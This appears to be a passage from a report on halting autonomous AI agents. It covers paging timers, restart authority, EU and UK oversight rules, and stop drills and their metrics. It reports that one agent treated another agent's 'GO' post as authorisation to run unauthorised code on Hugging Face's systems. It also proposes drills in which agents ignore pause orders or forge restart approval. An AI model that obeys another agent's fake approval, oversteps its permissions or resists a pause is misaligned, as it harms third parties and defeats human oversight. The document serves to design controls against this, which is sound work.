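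A timer can pause the agents when nobody responds to an alarm. For example, the system could page one person immediately, a second person after five minutes and a third after ten, then pause the agents after 15 if nobody has responded. If each person answers 90% of pages and their misses are independent, all three will miss one alert in a thousand. But a failure of the paging service would make all three miss the alert, so the timer has to run on a separate system.

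OpenAI is building towards different levels of response and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. This would be much faster than human review, but it would also remove the person who can catch a false alarm. An operator could introduce it gradually by first letting the monitor recommend shutdowns and recording how often people agree, then letting it act alone only where its recommendations have proved reliable.

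More people should be able to stop agents than to restart them. Any trained person on call should be able to stop a group without a manager's permission. Restarting should require two people, including one who understands the agents' behaviour, and a written explanation of what went wrong. OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July without such an explanation, and its new rules are meant to specify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

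Agents must not be able to imitate that approval. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Permission to restart should therefore come through a system that agents can't write to, and the tools should stay locked until it arrives.

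Deciding when to pause can be easier before an emergency. OpenAI had committed to pausing development if a model reached its "Critical" level of risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model reached that level for cybersecurity, and that the company then stopped AI development over safety for the first time. OpenAI described the cost and delays as significant, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Committing in advance doesn't remove that cost, but it makes it harder to argue during an incident that the cost is too high.

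### What law and supervisors require in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Depending on the risk and circumstances, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

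Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under a deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Many agents, including most that order office supplies, are unlikely to count as high-risk.

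UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks, says it is unclear what human-in-the-loop rules require of agents, and that such rules can seem to conflict with the purpose of autonomous systems. Requiring a person to approve every action would conflict with that purpose, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require this. An automatic monitor with a safe stop and a competent overseer could meet much of what the article requires, provided the overseer can understand what the agents are doing.

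UK financial regulators have put more emphasis on responsibility. On 24 November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed and scale. Firms must identify which of these activities need authorisation and consider the resilience of their systems. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) adds that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. A bank therefore can't pass its responsibility to the supplier of its agents or monitor, or excuse a failure by saying that a circuit breaker acted automatically.

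The same month, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, jointly published practices on cyber risk. The regulators warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack, but the practices are not binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) summarises an earlier FCA review of several firms, which describes safeguards such as limits on models' permissions and human approval for higher-risk actions.

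Supervisors seem to be moving away from expecting a person to check everything, which Breeden called unlikely to be realistic for agents. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important. In October 2026, a global financial watchdog asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Such triggers are compatible with automated monitoring of routine actions, but a firm has to decide, and be able to explain, where the automation ends.

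### Drills and measures

The most useful overall measure is the time from the first sign of harm until the agents stop. Operators should divide this time into stages, because delays at each stage have different remedies. In the OpenAI case, detection took about 98% of the time between the first message on the main board and the first stop, so a faster response to the alert could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

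Issuing a stop order is not the same as stopping. The clock should run until someone has confirmed, from records outside the agents' control, that no agent or sub-agent is still acting. An operator can track these measures:

| Measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| First sign to alarm | The monitor is missing evidence or reading it too late |
| Alarm to a person's response | The on-call system is unreliable |
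| Response to decision | The alarm is unclear, or people doubt their authority |
| Decision to confirmed stop | The operator has lost track of agents or their access |
| Needless halts per month | The limits are too strict, or someone is provoking them |
| Payments or records left wrong after a halt | The safe state is badly designed |

The slowest drill times matter more than the median. If nine drills take four minutes each and a tenth takes three hours because the only person with the password is asleep, the median is still four minutes.

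Operators can run most drills in a test copy of the system, where they plant harmful actions without telling responders when the drill will happen. Some drills should happen at night, and some should disable part of the response, such as the monitor, the paging service or the main stop button. In a drill, one agent could ignore messages telling it to pause, and another could post a false permission to restart. Operators should also regularly stop a small group of real agents doing low-stakes work, since a test copy may not include every connection that matters.

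A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If 20 in a row succeed, the operator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. The operator should repeat the drills whenever it adds a new type of agent, changes the agents' permissions or replaces the people on call.
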